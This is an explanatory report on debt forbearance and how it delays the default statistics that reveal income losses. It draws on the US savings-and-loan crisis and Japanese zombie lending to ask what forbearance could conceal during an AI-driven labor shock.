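# Debt forbearance and an AI labor shock: what governments could mask, and what that would conceal

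## What forbearance is and what defaults reveal

Forbearance means letting a borrower, a firm or a bank postpone an obligation without the usual penalty. Governments and lenders have used it in many crises, pausing mortgage payments, excusing firms from filing for bankruptcy, keeping insolvent banks open and paying employers to keep staff who had nothing to do. These measures spare people hardship, at least for a while. They also distort the statistics that outsiders use to judge how bad a crisis is, because the foreclosures they prevent or delay are not counted.

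If AI put large numbers of people out of work, a government could suspend their debt payments, as many governments did during the COVID-19 pandemic. No government appears to have adopted such a plan for AI job losses, but past episodes of forbearance offer some evidence on whether it would hide the effects of AI and so delay other policies.

Suppose a household takes home $8,000 a month after tax, pays $2,400 on its mortgage and spends $5,000 on everything else. The earner loses the job and, once the savings run out, misses a payment. The loan is now delinquent, which means only that a payment is late. Default is a failure to pay that is long or serious enough for the lender to act on it. In research on US mortgages, the threshold is commonly three missed payments. The lender may then foreclose, which means taking the house and selling it.

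The lender may instead grant forbearance, which lets the household pause or reduce its payments. According to *What is mortgage forbearance?*, a guide for borrowers from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), the household still owes the full amount, and interest may continue to accrue. It may have to repay the missed amount all at once when the pause ends, or it may repay at the end of the mortgage. If it made reduced payments, it can make up the difference through higher payments later. A moratorium is forbearance that a law orders for a whole class of debts or proceedings.

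Suppose a printing firm owes its bank $1 million and owns machines, stock and unpaid customer invoices worth $800,000. The firm is insolvent in one sense because it owes more than it owns, even if it has never missed an interest payment. It is insolvent in the more familiar sense once it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. "Insolvency" can also mean the legal process that follows, in which the firm restructures its debts or an administrator sells its assets to repay creditors.

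The bank can put off that process by easing the terms of the loan, which supervisors also call forbearance. *Prudential treatment of problem assets* (2017), a Bank for International Settlements summary of rules for banks worldwide, applies the term when a borrower is in financial difficulty and the bank grants a concession it would not otherwise consider. Under the same rules, a loan is "non-performing" once it is more than 90 days late, or once full repayment looks unlikely unless the bank sells the collateral. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's guidance, covered in the same summary, lets banks class an eased loan as either performing or non-performing. If the bank rewrites the printer's loan on day 60, the loan may therefore never cross the 90-day line, and whether it counts as non-performing then depends largely on the bank's own view of the printer's prospects. If the bank itself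 fails its capital or accounting rules, its regulator may let it stay open or report losses late, which is called supervisory forbearance.

### From a lost job to a vote in Congress

When someone loses a job, the household and the employer know that day. The public learns of such losses in aggregate, from the monthly unemployment rate. The mortgage lender usually doesn't find out then, because mortgage-servicing records don't include a borrower's current income (Ganong and Noel 2023, *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*).

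A lender first learns that a borrower is in trouble when a payment is missed. The servicer, the company that collects the payments, sees this within days, while everyone else waits for a quarterly report. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *National Delinquency Survey* uses servicers' reports on almost 40 million US home loans and counts a loan as delinquent once a payment is late. At the end of September 2026, 4.42 percent of mortgages were delinquent, according to survey results published on 19 November and reproduced by the housing blogger McBride (2026) in *MBA*. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's report, published on 10 November, also covers credit cards, car loans and student loans. It put the share of loans in some form of trouble at 5 percent, according to Derby (2026) in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*.

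A worker who lost a job on 1 July and missed the August payment would thus have entered the published figures in November. If the missed payments continued, the loan would reach 90 days late only at the end of October, after the September cut-off, and would first be counted as such in the year-end survey. The previous year-end survey, the Mortgage Bankers Association's *Mortgage Delinquencies Increase in the Fourth Quarter of 2025* (2026), came out on 12 February. On a similar schedule, the default would be published more than seven months after the layoff, or later if the worker had savings to cover the first payments.

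When the default does come, it is fairly good evidence that the borrower has lost income. Many economists doubted this after 2008 because they believed that borrowers were walking away from houses worth less than their loans. Ganong and Noel linked the mortgage records of 3.2 million borrowers to their bank accounts, then compared "underwater" defaulters, who owed more than the house was worth, with defaulters who owed less. The second group gained nothing by walking away, so some misfortune must have pushed them into default, and their incomes had dropped sharply in the months before. The incomes of underwater defaulters had dropped almost identically. Ganong and Noel therefore estimate that only 6 percent of underwater defaults were purely strategic, against earlier estimates of 30 to 70 percent. The other 94 percent required a negative life event, but that could be illness or divorce,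 so a default is not proof of a layoff.

Foreclosure comes next, and the Mortgage Bankers Association tracks that too (0.71 percent of loans were in foreclosure at the end of September 2026). The courts count the printer's failure in their insolvency filings. The lender then records the loss. US banks report the value of the foreclosed homes they hold to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which publishes the total each quarter. McBride (2026), in *Q3 Update*, put the total at $1.14 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 20 percent in a year, and called such holdings a lagging indicator.

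Foreclosed houses add to the supply for sale and push prices down, which leaves more owners owing more than their homes are worth. Wachter (2021), commenting on a study of pandemic debt relief, puts foreclosures in the global financial crisis at 8 million and describes how falling prices forced more of them. Lenders that had lost capital also slowed their lending. By this point the decline is visible to anyone in the house-price indices.

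The last link is political, and the evidence for it is unusually direct. In July 2008 Congress passed a foreclosure prevention act that offered up to $300 billion of federal insurance for renegotiated mortgages. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2009), in *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*, compared the votes of Republican members, since the Democrats all voted the same way. A mortgage default rate one standard deviation higher in a member's district made a yes vote 12.6 percentage points more likely. Members responded to the rise in defaults since 2005, not to the level before it, and they responded more strongly where elections were close. Defaults on credit cards and car loans, which the act did not cover, had no effect on their votes. It is unclear from the votes alone whether members were reacting to the statistics or to distressed constituents, but a payment pause would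 have weakened both influences.

### Four things a government can suspend

A government can break this chain at several points, and each break affects a different statistic.

| What the government suspends | Figure that stops giving warning | Figure that still moves |
|---|---|---|
| Household debt payments | Delinquencies in credit files, foreclosures | Unemployment rate |
| Insolvency filings | Count of bankruptcies | Firms' sales and unpaid bills |
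| Closing of insolvent banks | Count of bank failures, cost to the deposit insurer | Late payments by the banks' borrowers |
| Layoffs | Unemployment rate | Hours worked, public spending on wages |

A mortgage pause doesn't change the unemployment rate, because people without work count as unemployed whether or not their payments are paused. US unemployment reached about 15 percent in April 2020 while recorded mortgage delinquencies fell. Economists have since estimated the "missing defaults", which are the defaults that past experience predicts from job losses, minus those recorded. Some mortgage statistics still captured the paused loans. As McBride notes, the Mortgage Bankers Association counted them as delinquent in 2020, although servicers did not report them as such to the credit bureaus. Its count of loans 90 days late jumped, while credit files showed borrowers in better shape than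 before.

Job-retention schemes act at the start of the chain, with the state paying part of wages so that employers keep workers they have no work for. The OECD's *Job retention schemes during the COVID-19 crisis* describes two designs. Short-time work, such as Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, subsidizes the hours employees do not work, while furlough schemes support only jobs that stop entirely for a time.

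Job retention schemes can have a very large effect on the unemployment rate. Scopelliti (2022), in *Comparing the euro area and U.S. labor market recoveries during COVID-19*, summarizes a New York Fed analysis in which US unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to 14.7 percent in April. In the euro area, where these schemes were widespread, it stayed near 7.5 percent through May. Yet between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, hours worked fell by 17 percent in the euro area, compared with 13 percent in the United States.

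Part of that contrast comes from definitions. INSEE, the French statistical office, explains in *Comparative employment and unemployment trends in the main Western countries in 2020* (2021) that a worker on the French short-time scheme keeps strong links with the job and so counts as employed. An American on "temporary layoff" has no contract and no pay from the employer, and counts as unemployed even when both sides expect a return. INSEE urges caution in comparing the two rates for this reason. Hours worked do not depend on how idle workers are classified, so they are the better guide during a job-retention scheme.

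Suspending one consequence can also delay later ones. If the law excuses the insolvent printer from filing, its employees keep their jobs for the time being and stay current on their mortgages. If a supervisor lets an insolvent bank stay open, the bank has a motive to be lenient with the printer, because writing off the loan would expose the bank's own lack of capital. After Japan's property crash, banks in this position kept alive what economists call zombie firms, firms whose profits fail to cover their interest for several years.

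### Temporary and lasting income loss

Suppose the household's lender agrees to a six-month pause. When it ends, the household owes $14,400 in missed payments, excluding interest. If the earner returns to the old salary, the household has $600 a month left after the mortgage and other spending, and can repay the arrears in two years. If the new job pays 30 percent less, monthly take-home income is $5,600, which leaves $600 after other spending toward the $2,400 mortgage payment. The household is then $1,800 short every month, even before repaying any arrears, and a second pause would only add to the debt. Moving the arrears to the end of the mortgage would not help either, because the household still could not afford the regular payment. It needs a smaller debt, a cheaper house or another source of income.

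During the pandemic, a video from the CFPB, a US regulator, recommended forbearance for "short-term financial difficulties". Wachter attributes much of the pandemic pause's success to borrowers being short of cash but not insolvent. Only 2 percent of households were underwater by June 2021, compared with 45 percent in 2009, and Wachter doubts that forbearance would have been enough if balance sheets had been as weak as in 2009. In the discussion printed with Wachter's comment, the economist Robert Hall added that most people who lost their jobs in 2020 could reasonably expect to get them back, and many did.

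The same limit applies to job subsidies. The OECD's *Job retention schemes during the COVID-19 lockdown and beyond* advised governments to narrow support to viable jobs as conditions improved, and to focus more on helping workers at risk of unemployment than on preserving their jobs.

A temporary loss of income and a lasting one look the same on the day of the layoff. One of the few ways to tell them apart is to see whether the borrower resumes paying, and a payment pause delays that evidence.

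An AI labor shock is a fast, large loss of jobs or pay that happens because AI does work people used to do. Much of the loss could last, since an employer that has automated a task has little reason to rehire people to do it.

### For and against letting defaults happen

A bank can value a weak borrower's loan for years on the hope that the borrower will recover, but a default makes that much harder. When a firm fails, its workers, premises and machines also become available to someone with a better use for them. The OECD warned in 2020 that job-retention schemes could obstruct the recovery if governments wound them down too slowly. Mian and colleagues suggest that markets may also underprice risk in normal times if people expect governments to rescue defaulters in a crisis.

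Defaults are a poor early warning, though, because they come months after the job losses and are noisy. *First look at May 2026 mortgage data* (2026), from the mortgage-data company ICE, reported that the US delinquency rate rose to 3.50 percent and attributed the rise to May ending on a Sunday, which meant many payments went through a day late. Larger changes can also have little to do with jobs. Marina Walsh of the Mortgage Bankers Association suggested that cuts to pandemic-era relief options may have added to borrowers' difficulties in 2026, and Derby reports that New York Fed researchers traced some distress to looser lending standards during the pandemic. Someone who watched only defaults could easily mistake the effects of a change in lending rules for an AI labor shock.

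The more serious objection is that defaults also destroy value. Only some US states require lenders to go to court before foreclosing. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi used this difference to isolate the effect of foreclosures in *Foreclosures, House Prices, and the Real Economy* (2015). From 2007 to 2009, lenders in states without the requirement were twice as likely to foreclose on delinquent owners, and the extra foreclosures caused large falls in house prices, residential investment and consumer demand.

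House prices rebounded more strongly in the states that foreclosed faster, but by 2012 five-year price gains were about the same in both groups, according to Chicago Booth's *Those quick foreclosures had an economic cost*. The economists regard the recovery data as less conclusive. Still, the result counts against the idea that taking losses quickly brings enough later benefit to make up for the harm, at least in housing.

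Many lenders seem to share that view when they expect borrowers to recover. *The lesson lenders learned from the Great Recession* (Colvin, 2021) describes how lenders eased terms on car loans and credit cards in 2020 without a government order, partly because repossessing cars and chasing cardholders costs money. The waste can be worse when firms default. A sound business may fail because its customers disappear for six months, and its staff will have left by the time the customers return.

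When a loss of income is temporary, the information a default provides rarely justifies the harm it causes. Allowing defaults makes more sense when the loss is lasting, because the borrower will probably default anyway, later and with a larger debt. Even then, a government can find out roughly how many people cannot pay without evicting anyone. In 2020, the Mortgage Bankers Association's count of paused loans gave a rough estimate while the borrowers stayed in their homes.

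How much a pause conceals therefore depends on who is still tracking the losses and whether anyone with power acts on that information. In every case, from the American savings and loans of the 1980s to the software companies whose lenders are now deferring payments, three dates matter: when insiders knew of the losses, when published figures showed them, and when the law changed.

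## US savings and loans, 1980–1989: insolvent lenders kept open

In 1980 the United States had about 4,000 federally insured savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and made home loans, mostly at fixed rates. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated them and ran the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), the fund that repaid depositors if a thrift failed. During the 1980s the Board let hundreds of insolvent thrifts stay open and changed its accounting rules so that many of them looked solvent.

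### How rising interest rates made thrifts insolvent

A thrift that had lent $100,000 in mortgages at a fixed 8 percent collected about $8,000 a year in interest, while its depositors could withdraw their money at short notice. Market rates rose steeply after 1979, and the three-month Treasury bill rate peaked at 16.3 percent in May 1981, according to Thomson (1993), in *The Cost of Buying Time*. Savers moved their money to investments that paid more, so Congress began to lift the legal ceilings on deposit rates. But a thrift that paid 12 percent on $100,000 of deposits to fund those 8 percent mortgages lost $4,000 a year.

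If the thrift sold the mortgage, a buyer who could earn more on a new loan might pay only $80,000 for it, leaving the thrift $20,000 short of what it owed its depositors. The thrift was therefore insolvent at market value even if every borrower paid on time. Standard accounting let it keep the mortgage on its books at $100,000 until it sold the loan, so its accounts did not show the loss.

Edward Kane, an economist at Boston College, estimated that two-thirds of thrifts were insolvent at market value by the end of 1982, with a combined shortfall of perhaps $109 billion. *The Failure and Survival of Thrifts* (Benston, Carhill and Olasov, 1991) cites this figure but warns that such estimates may be too high, because they value mortgages at peak interest rates that thrifts and their regulator expected to fall. If rates did fall, only part of the shortfall would disappear, because homeowners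 with expensive new mortgages would refinance, and thrifts would gain less than they had lost when rates rose.

### How the Board changed the figures

A lender's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. The Board required thrifts to hold capital worth 5 percent of their insured deposits, then cut this to 4 percent in November 1980 and 3 percent in January 1982. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* describes how the Board also widened the definition of capital. From September 1981, a thrift that sold a $100,000 mortgage for $80,000 could spread the $20,000 loss over ten years and list as an asset whatever it had not yet deducted. In the same month, the FSLIC began buying certificates from weak thrifts, usually with promissory notes rather than cash, and the thrifts counted the certificates as capital. In late 1982, the Board let thrifts count the increased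 value of their office buildings as capital too.

The change to the accounting rules for goodwill probably mattered most. Suppose a healthy thrift paid nothing to take over an insolvent one that had $100,000 of deposits. Its borrowers also owed $100,000, but their mortgages were worth only $80,000. The buyer recorded the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill. Because it expected the borrowers to repay in full, it could also book the $20,000 discount on their mortgages as income over about ten years, or $2,000 a year. Until 1982 it had to write off the goodwill over the same period, so the two entries cancelled out. In July 1982 the Board allowed 40 years, which cut the annual write-off to $500. The buyer could then report $1,500 a year in profit for a decade from the takeover alone. Goodwill in the industry grew from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when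 it made up two-thirds of all the capital that thrifts reported to the Board.

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), measured the combined effect in *Thrift Industry* (1987) for the 222 thrifts that were insolvent under standard accounting at the end of 1982. Their capital was 1.18 percent of assets under the Board's rules, minus 3.37 percent without the deferred losses, certificates and revalued buildings, and minus 7.48 percent without goodwill as well. A thrift with $1 billion in assets could therefore report about $12 million in capital when its capital without these items was about minus $75 million.

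The number of insolvent thrifts at the end of 1982 thus depends on the definition of insolvency. The count was 80 under the Board's rules, 222 under standard accounting, and 415 with goodwill excluded. Kane's market-value estimate implies about 2,200.

The Board's rules also limited its own enforcement powers, because it could act only on the basis of capital as those rules defined it. By that measure, 71 thrifts with $14.8 billion in assets were insolvent at the end of 1984. The FDIC's figures in the table below, which don't count goodwill and similar assets toward capital, show almost ten times as many insolvent thrifts, with 24 times the assets.

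| Year | Insolvent thrifts open at year-end | Their assets ($ billion) | Failures during the year | FSLIC reserves ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | 0.4 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 1981 | 112 | 28.5 | 34 | 6.2 |
| 1982 | 415 | 220.0 | 73 | 6.3 |
| 1983 | 515 | 284.6 | 51 | 6.4 |
| 1984 | 695 | 360.2 | 26 | 5.6 |
| 1985 | 705 | 358.3 | 54 | 4.6 |
| 1986 | 672 | 343.1 | 65 | −6.3 |
| 1987 | 672 | 353.8 | 59 | −13.7 |
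| 1988 | 508 | 297.3 | 190 | −75.0 |
| 1989 | 516 | 290.8 | n/a | n/a |

Between 1982 and 1984 the number of thrift failures fell by almost two-thirds, while the number of insolvent thrifts rose by two-thirds. The failure count alone suggested that the industry was recovering. According to *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, many observers did think the crisis was over as interest rates came down.

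### Why an insolvent thrift gambles

Suppose a thrift has assets worth 95 and owes 100 in insured deposits. If the regulator closes it today, the owners get nothing and the insurer loses 5. If it stays open, the owners can invest everything in a property project that pays 110 with probability 0.4 and 70 with probability 0.6.

| | Close now | Project succeeds (0.4) | Project fails (0.6) | Average if the thrift bets |
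|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of assets | 95 | 110 | 70 | 86 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Insurer loses | 5 | 0 | 30 | 18 |

The project is a bad investment, since it turns 95 into an average of 86. The owners still want it because they keep the gain if it succeeds and the insurer bears the loss if it fails. The insurer's expected loss rises by 13, from 5 to 18. On average, 4 of that goes to the owners and the other 9 is wasted. The depositors have no reason to object because the insurer will repay them either way.

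Owners with enough of their own money at stake would refuse the same gamble. If the assets were worth 115, a project that gained 15 or lost 25 would leave the owners with 30 or nothing, an average of 12, which is less than the 15 they already had. Capital requirements are meant to ensure that owners have enough at stake, but the Board had relaxed them just as the thrifts' capital ran out.

Congress meanwhile passed laws in 1980 and 1982 that let thrifts make riskier loans, including loans to developers for the full appraised value of a project, and raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Thrift assets grew by 56 percent between 1982 and 1985, more than twice as fast as those of banks. According to Thomson, the thrifts that failed later in the decade more than doubled their assets over the same period. Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13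 million to more than $300 million in two years by offering high rates to depositors, and failed in March 1984.

Losses on construction loans could also stay hidden for a time. In an example from the FDIC, a developer asks for $1 million for two years at 12 percent, plus a fee of $40,000. The thrift lends $1.28 million and pays itself the fee and all the interest out of the loan. It reports healthy income, and the developer cannot miss an interest payment for two years, even if nobody wants to buy the houses.

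It is less certain how much of this growth was deliberate gambling. The incentive in the example applies to owners, and in 1980 about four-fifths of thrifts were mutuals, which have no shareholders. By 1986, though, after the Board relaxed its ownership rules, stock companies held 64 percent of the industry's assets. Benston and colleagues wrote that research had not firmly established the effect of leaving insolvent thrifts open. Benston and Carhill later argued that many troubled thrifts had avoided excessive risk. Fraud received most of the press attention but, according to Thomson, accounted for only about a tenth of the cost.

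Insolvent thrifts also harmed healthy ones by bidding up deposit rates to keep cash coming in. By 1987, even sound thrifts in Texas had to pay about half a percentage point more than those elsewhere. Kane called the insolvent thrifts zombies, a term economists later applied to the borrowers that Japanese banks kept alive.

### What the delay cost

The first forecasts of the cost were much too low. Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* reports that in the year before Congress acted, most projections for closing the remaining thrifts ranged from $30 billion to $50 billion. By June 1991 the official range was $100 billion to $160 billion. The direct cost of those closures came to $82.7 billion, below that range, as a stronger economy raised the price of the thrifts' assets. Including the thrifts that the FSLIC had dealt with since 1986 and some indirect costs, the total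 was $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion. The FDIC's history puts the total at about $160 billion. Some estimates ran as high as $500 billion, but many of the larger ones included decades of interest on the money borrowed.

Curry and Shibut blame the low forecasts partly on forbearance. Forecasters had to rely on the thrifts' financial reports, which were out of date and followed the relaxed accounting rules. Examiners had visited too rarely to correct the reports' errors. When officials finally reviewed the assets, they found much larger losses than the reports had shown.

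Congress relied on the early forecasts when it passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act in August 1989. The act abolished the Board and the FSLIC, phased out goodwill as capital, and gave a new agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, $50 billion to deal with failed thrifts. That was not enough, and Congress passed three more funding laws by 1993. The agency dealt with 747 thrifts in all. Healthy thrifts had taken over insolvent ones on the promise that goodwill would count as capital. They sued the government, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the act had broken the government's contracts with them.

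Much of the $153 billion would have been lost even if the Board had acted promptly. A national commission estimated in 1993 that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Subtracting that from the final total does not give the cost of delay, because many thrifts that failed later were still solvent in 1983.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated how much delay added to the cost of resolving insolvent thrifts. It studied 1,130 thrifts that the government had closed or otherwise resolved since 1980 or expected to resolve in 1991, at a total cost of $127 billion in 1990 dollars. They had been insolvent for 38 months on average. The CBO estimated the market value of each thrift's assets and liabilities when the thrift first reported insolvency, and concluded that acting then would have cost $61 billion, or $66 billion less. Reischauer (1991), the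 CBO's director, told Congress that prompt closure could have halved the federal cost.

Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC*, point out that this method is biased because the study covered only thrifts that failed and left out those that forbearance had saved. *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker defending the study, replies that allowing for surviving thrifts lowered the estimate by only $1.5 billion. That correction relied on the CBO's forecast that 70 percent of the once-insolvent survivors would still fail.

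DeGennaro and Thomson avoided the problem by following 952 thrifts that were short of capital at the end of 1979, whether or not they later failed. Closing the 362 that failed by mid-1992 cost more than twice what it would have cost to deal with all 952 in 1980. Benston and Carhill, however, used reports for 1985 to 1989 to argue that forbearance had benefited taxpayers. The dates may explain part of the disagreement. A study that starts in 1985 misses the earlier years, when closing thrifts could have prevented the riskiest lending. The economist Lawrence White believed that closing thrifts from 1986 onward could no longer have saved the FSLIC much money.

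Some losses were still growing quickly in 1988, when a group of insolvent thrifts with $113.5 billion in assets lost $14.8 billion, or 13 cents per dollar of assets (Brumbaugh 1989). On this evidence, delay probably cost taxpayers tens of billions of dollars. The CBO's estimate of half is a reasonable central figure, but it depends on a model of what the thrifts were worth when they first became insolvent.

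### Why officials waited

Waiting was defensible in 1982, because high interest rates had caused the losses and rates tend to fall again. Rates did fall, and some thrifts recovered. GAO traced the 222 thrifts that were insolvent at the end of 1982. By September 1986, 65 were solvent again, 80 were still insolvent, and the rest had closed, merged or reorganized. Only 25 had both healthy capital and a profit. Over the same period the total number of insolvent thrifts doubled to 445, and Board officials told GAO that nearly all the remaining trouble came from bad assets, which lower interest rates would not fix.

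By then the FSLIC could not afford to close them. Even at the end of 1982, its $6.3 billion in reserves was only a quarter of what closing the insolvent thrifts would have cost. The Board needed Congress to approve more money, and the Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem. The Treasury and the White House budget office urged the Board to use promissory notes instead, because these did not immediately add to the deficit.

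Federal budget accounting made it easy to keep insolvent thrifts open. The budget recorded the cost of deposit insurance when cash changed hands, and *Budgetary Treatment of Deposit Insurance* (1991), a CBO study, describes how this delayed recognition of losses that had already occurred. Closing thrifts in 1983 would have added billions of dollars to that year's deficit, which a president could avoid by waiting, even as the eventual cost grew.

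*Regulatory Incentives and the Thrift Crisis* (Kroszner and Strahan, 1996) shows how regulators who lacked cash looked for private money. They encouraged weak mutual thrifts to become stock companies, which brought in nearly $10 billion from investors. As an inducement, regulators let the thrifts pay dividends when they should have been rebuilding their capital.

Kane offers a less charitable explanation, which is that regulators are supposed to protect taxpayers but also have careers to protect and politicians to please. As long as the Board's rules hid the thrifts' losses, the FSLIC did not have to record what it would owe their depositors, and Kane and Yu argue that this protected the reputations of its top officials. Officials who closed hundreds of thrifts would be blamed at once, but if they waited, they might leave office before the losses had to be paid.

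The industry also wanted delay, and it had influence. Thrifts owned the regional banks that supervised them. When the Board tried to restrain the fastest-growing thrifts in 1984, the industry, the administration and key members of Congress all resisted. Thrifts then fought attempts to refill the insurance fund in 1986 and 1987, because regulators could use the money to close them.

The motives are hard to rank, because each was a reason to keep insolvent thrifts open. The empty fund seems to have mattered most after 1985, since even a determined regulator could not have closed the thrifts without money to repay their depositors. In 1982 hope and politics probably mattered more, because nobody had seriously tried to get the money.

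### Forbearance for farm and energy banks

The FDIC, which insured commercial banks, also used forbearance, with better results. In March 1986 the three federal bank regulators announced a programme that temporarily exempted banks hurt by the slump in farming and energy from the normal capital requirement. Many of these banks survived.

Regulators granted relief to banks that were well managed and had a reasonable chance of recovery, and could end it if a bank got worse. Farm banks as a group still had capital equal to about 10 percent of their assets in the mid-1980s, so most of their owners had something to lose. According to the FDIC, farm groups complained that the regulators were too strict, and Congress responded in 1987 by letting farm banks spread their loan losses over time.

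The programme's record doesn't prove that forbearance saved these banks, because regulators had picked those most likely to survive, and some would have survived without help.

The FDIC's treatment of mutual savings banks is a closer comparison, because high interest rates had hurt them in the same way as thrifts. The FDIC and the FSLIC both issued the same kind of capital certificates under the 1982 law, and the FDIC used them more widely. But the FDIC used accounting devices less, restricted the savings banks' growth, and had the money to close the ones that failed. Some of the surviving banks later got into trouble, but they cost far less than the thrifts did.

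Regulators can also grant forbearance without distorting the accounts. In February 1987 the Board said it would stop inflating the capital of weak thrifts and instead exempt those that qualified from the minimum capital requirement. The thrifts would stay open, but their accounts would show how little capital they had. The Board could have done the same in 1981, though the published accounts would then have prompted questions about how it planned to repay depositors.

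### When insiders, the public and Congress caught up

Insiders knew of the losses by 1982. The Board was already rewriting its rules to keep thrifts open, and 415 thrifts were insolvent by their own reports if goodwill was excluded. Richard Pratt, a former chairman of the Board, told Congress in 1990 that the cleanup would already have cost about $100 billion in 1982.

Official figures showed that the insurer was insolvent in May 1987, when GAO reported that its liabilities exceeded its assets by $3 billion to $7 billion. Economists had already been publishing estimates of the industry's market-value losses since 1982, and in August 1986 the Heritage Foundation's *Confronting the Savings and Loan Industry Crisis* called the insurer effectively bankrupt.

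In August 1987, Congress let the FSLIC borrow up to $10.8 billion, far less than it needed. The savings and loan crisis barely came up in the 1988 presidential election. The reform law was enacted on 9 August 1989, about seven years after insiders knew of the problem and two years after GAO's report.

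## Japan, 1992–2005: banks keep insolvent borrowers alive

Japanese share prices peaked in 1989 and fell about 60 percent within three years. Commercial land prices fell by about half in the decade after 1992, which cut the value of the collateral behind many bank loans. US regulators had kept insolvent lenders open, but in Japan weak lenders also kept insolvent borrowers going, often by lending them the money to pay their interest.

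### Why a weak bank renews a bad loan

The international Basel standards required banks with foreign operations to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and the minimum for domestic banks was 4 percent. A bank that classed a loan as "at risk" usually had to set aside 70 percent of it as a reserve, according to *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008). Suppose an international bank has lent ¥1,000 billion and has ¥90 billion of capital, and a builder that owes it ¥20 billion can no longer repay. Classing that loan as at risk would take ¥14 billion out of the bank's capital and leave it with a ratio of 7.7 percent, below the minimum.

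If the bank cut the builder's interest rate instead, it could put the loan in a milder category called "special attention". The reserve would then be at most 15 percent, or ¥3 billion, and the ratio would be 8.7 percent.

Lending the builder more was cheaper still. *Unnatural Selection* (Peek and Rosengren, 2003) explains that a bank had to report a loan as non-performing if the borrower missed interest payments for more than three months, if the bank restructured the loan, or if the borrower declared bankruptcy. At an interest rate of 2 percent, the builder needed only ¥400 million of new credit a year to cover its interest and avoid all three. This practice, which economists call evergreening, also gave the bank time in which the borrower might recover or the government might rescue it.

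Officials allowed this because the budget deficit was growing, voters were tired of paying for bank rescues, and a wave of bankruptcies would have made both problems worse. The government pressed banks to lend more to small and medium-sized firms, especially after 1998. When foreign investors bought a failed bank, renamed it Shinsei and began refusing credit to weak borrowers, the head of Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) said that "Shinsei should behave in line with other Japanese banks". Custom also contributed, because most large firms had a "main bank" that people expected to support them in trouble.

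### Which firms got new credit

Japanese data record how much each listed firm owes to each of its lenders, so economists could test whether banks favored weak borrowers. Peek and Rosengren combined these records with the accounts of firms and banks for 1993 to 1999. Each of their roughly 97,000 observations covered one firm and one of its banks in one year, and they checked whether the bank had increased its lending to the firm.

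Weaker firms were more likely to get additional credit. Even at banks well above their capital minimum, the odds of an increase were about 17 percent higher for a firm whose return on assets was one standard deviation below average, and about 18 percent higher for a firm whose liquid assets were similarly low. A firm's main bank was also much more likely than its other banks to increase lending to it.

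Banks close to their capital minimum favored weak firms more strongly than other banks did. Peek and Rosengren's estimates imply that being within one percentage point of the minimum raised the odds of new credit by less than 10 percent for an average firm, but by nearly 30 percent for a firm one standard deviation weaker on both profits and liquidity.

Share prices and non-bank lending both suggest that banks were not lending to these firms because they knew something good that the firms' accounts did not show. Between 1996 and 1998, the shares of firms that received more credit did about 2.4 percent worse over the following year than those of other firms, and worse still if the credit came from their main bank. Insurers and other non-bank lenders had less reason to hide bad loans, and those with no corporate ties to the borrower showed no significant tendency to lend more to weak firms.

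The role of capital rules is less certain. The published version of the study (Peek and Rosengren, 2005) again reported that evergreening was more common at banks near the minimum capital ratio. *Comment on Peek and Rosengren (2005) “Unnatural Selection”* (Inoue, Nakashima and Takahashi, 2016) reanalyzed the same data and found that better-capitalized banks also shifted credit from strong firms to weak ones, though to a lesser degree. It argues that a wish to protect capital ratios cannot explain this. But many of those banks were probably weaker than they looked. The governor of the Bank of Japan told parliament that Japanese banks' average capital ratio in March 2001 would have been 7 percent under US standards, not the reported 11 percent.

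Evidence from Ireland also suggests that reported capital is the wrong measure of a bank's motive to wait. Bergant and Kockerols (2018), in *Forbearance Patterns in the Post-Crisis Period*, studied Irish business loans from 2011 to 2016, after the government had rescued the main banks. The banks had plenty of capital on paper but also many bad loans. The odds that a risky borrower would get easier terms were 67 percent higher when a bank's bad loans equaled 134 percent of the capital and reserves available to absorb them than when they equaled 70 percent. The capital ratio had no clear effect once Bergant and Kockerols accounted for bad loans.

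### How to identify a zombie firm

Caballero and colleagues classified firms as zombies if they paid too little interest, rather than using the usual test of whether a firm's profits cover its interest. They wanted to know whether zombies harmed productivity and growth, and a definition based on poor performance would have assumed part of the answer.

They first calculated the least interest a firm could plausibly pay in a year. For short-term bank loans they used the prime rate, which banks charge their best borrowers, and for longer loans they used a five-year average of the long-term prime rate. For bonds they used the lowest rate on any convertible bond issued in the previous five years, which was zero from 1996 onward. If a firm owes ¥10 billion in short-term loans at 2 percent, ¥20 billion in long-term loans at 3 percent, and ¥10 billion in bonds at zero, its minimum interest bill is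 ¥800 million. If it pays only ¥500 million, a lender is probably subsidizing it, and it counts as a zombie for that year.

Caballero and colleagues applied this test to between 1,844 and 2,506 listed firms a year from 1981 to 2002. Up to 1993, zombies made up 5 to 15 percent of firms. After 1994 the share was always above 25 percent, and by the early 2000s it was about 30 percent. Zombies tended to be smaller than other firms, so they held only about 15 percent of assets. The problem was worst in industries with little foreign competition. In manufacturing, the zombie share of assets rose from 3 percent in 1981–1993 to 10 percent in 1996–2002, while in construction it rose from 4 to 20 percent.

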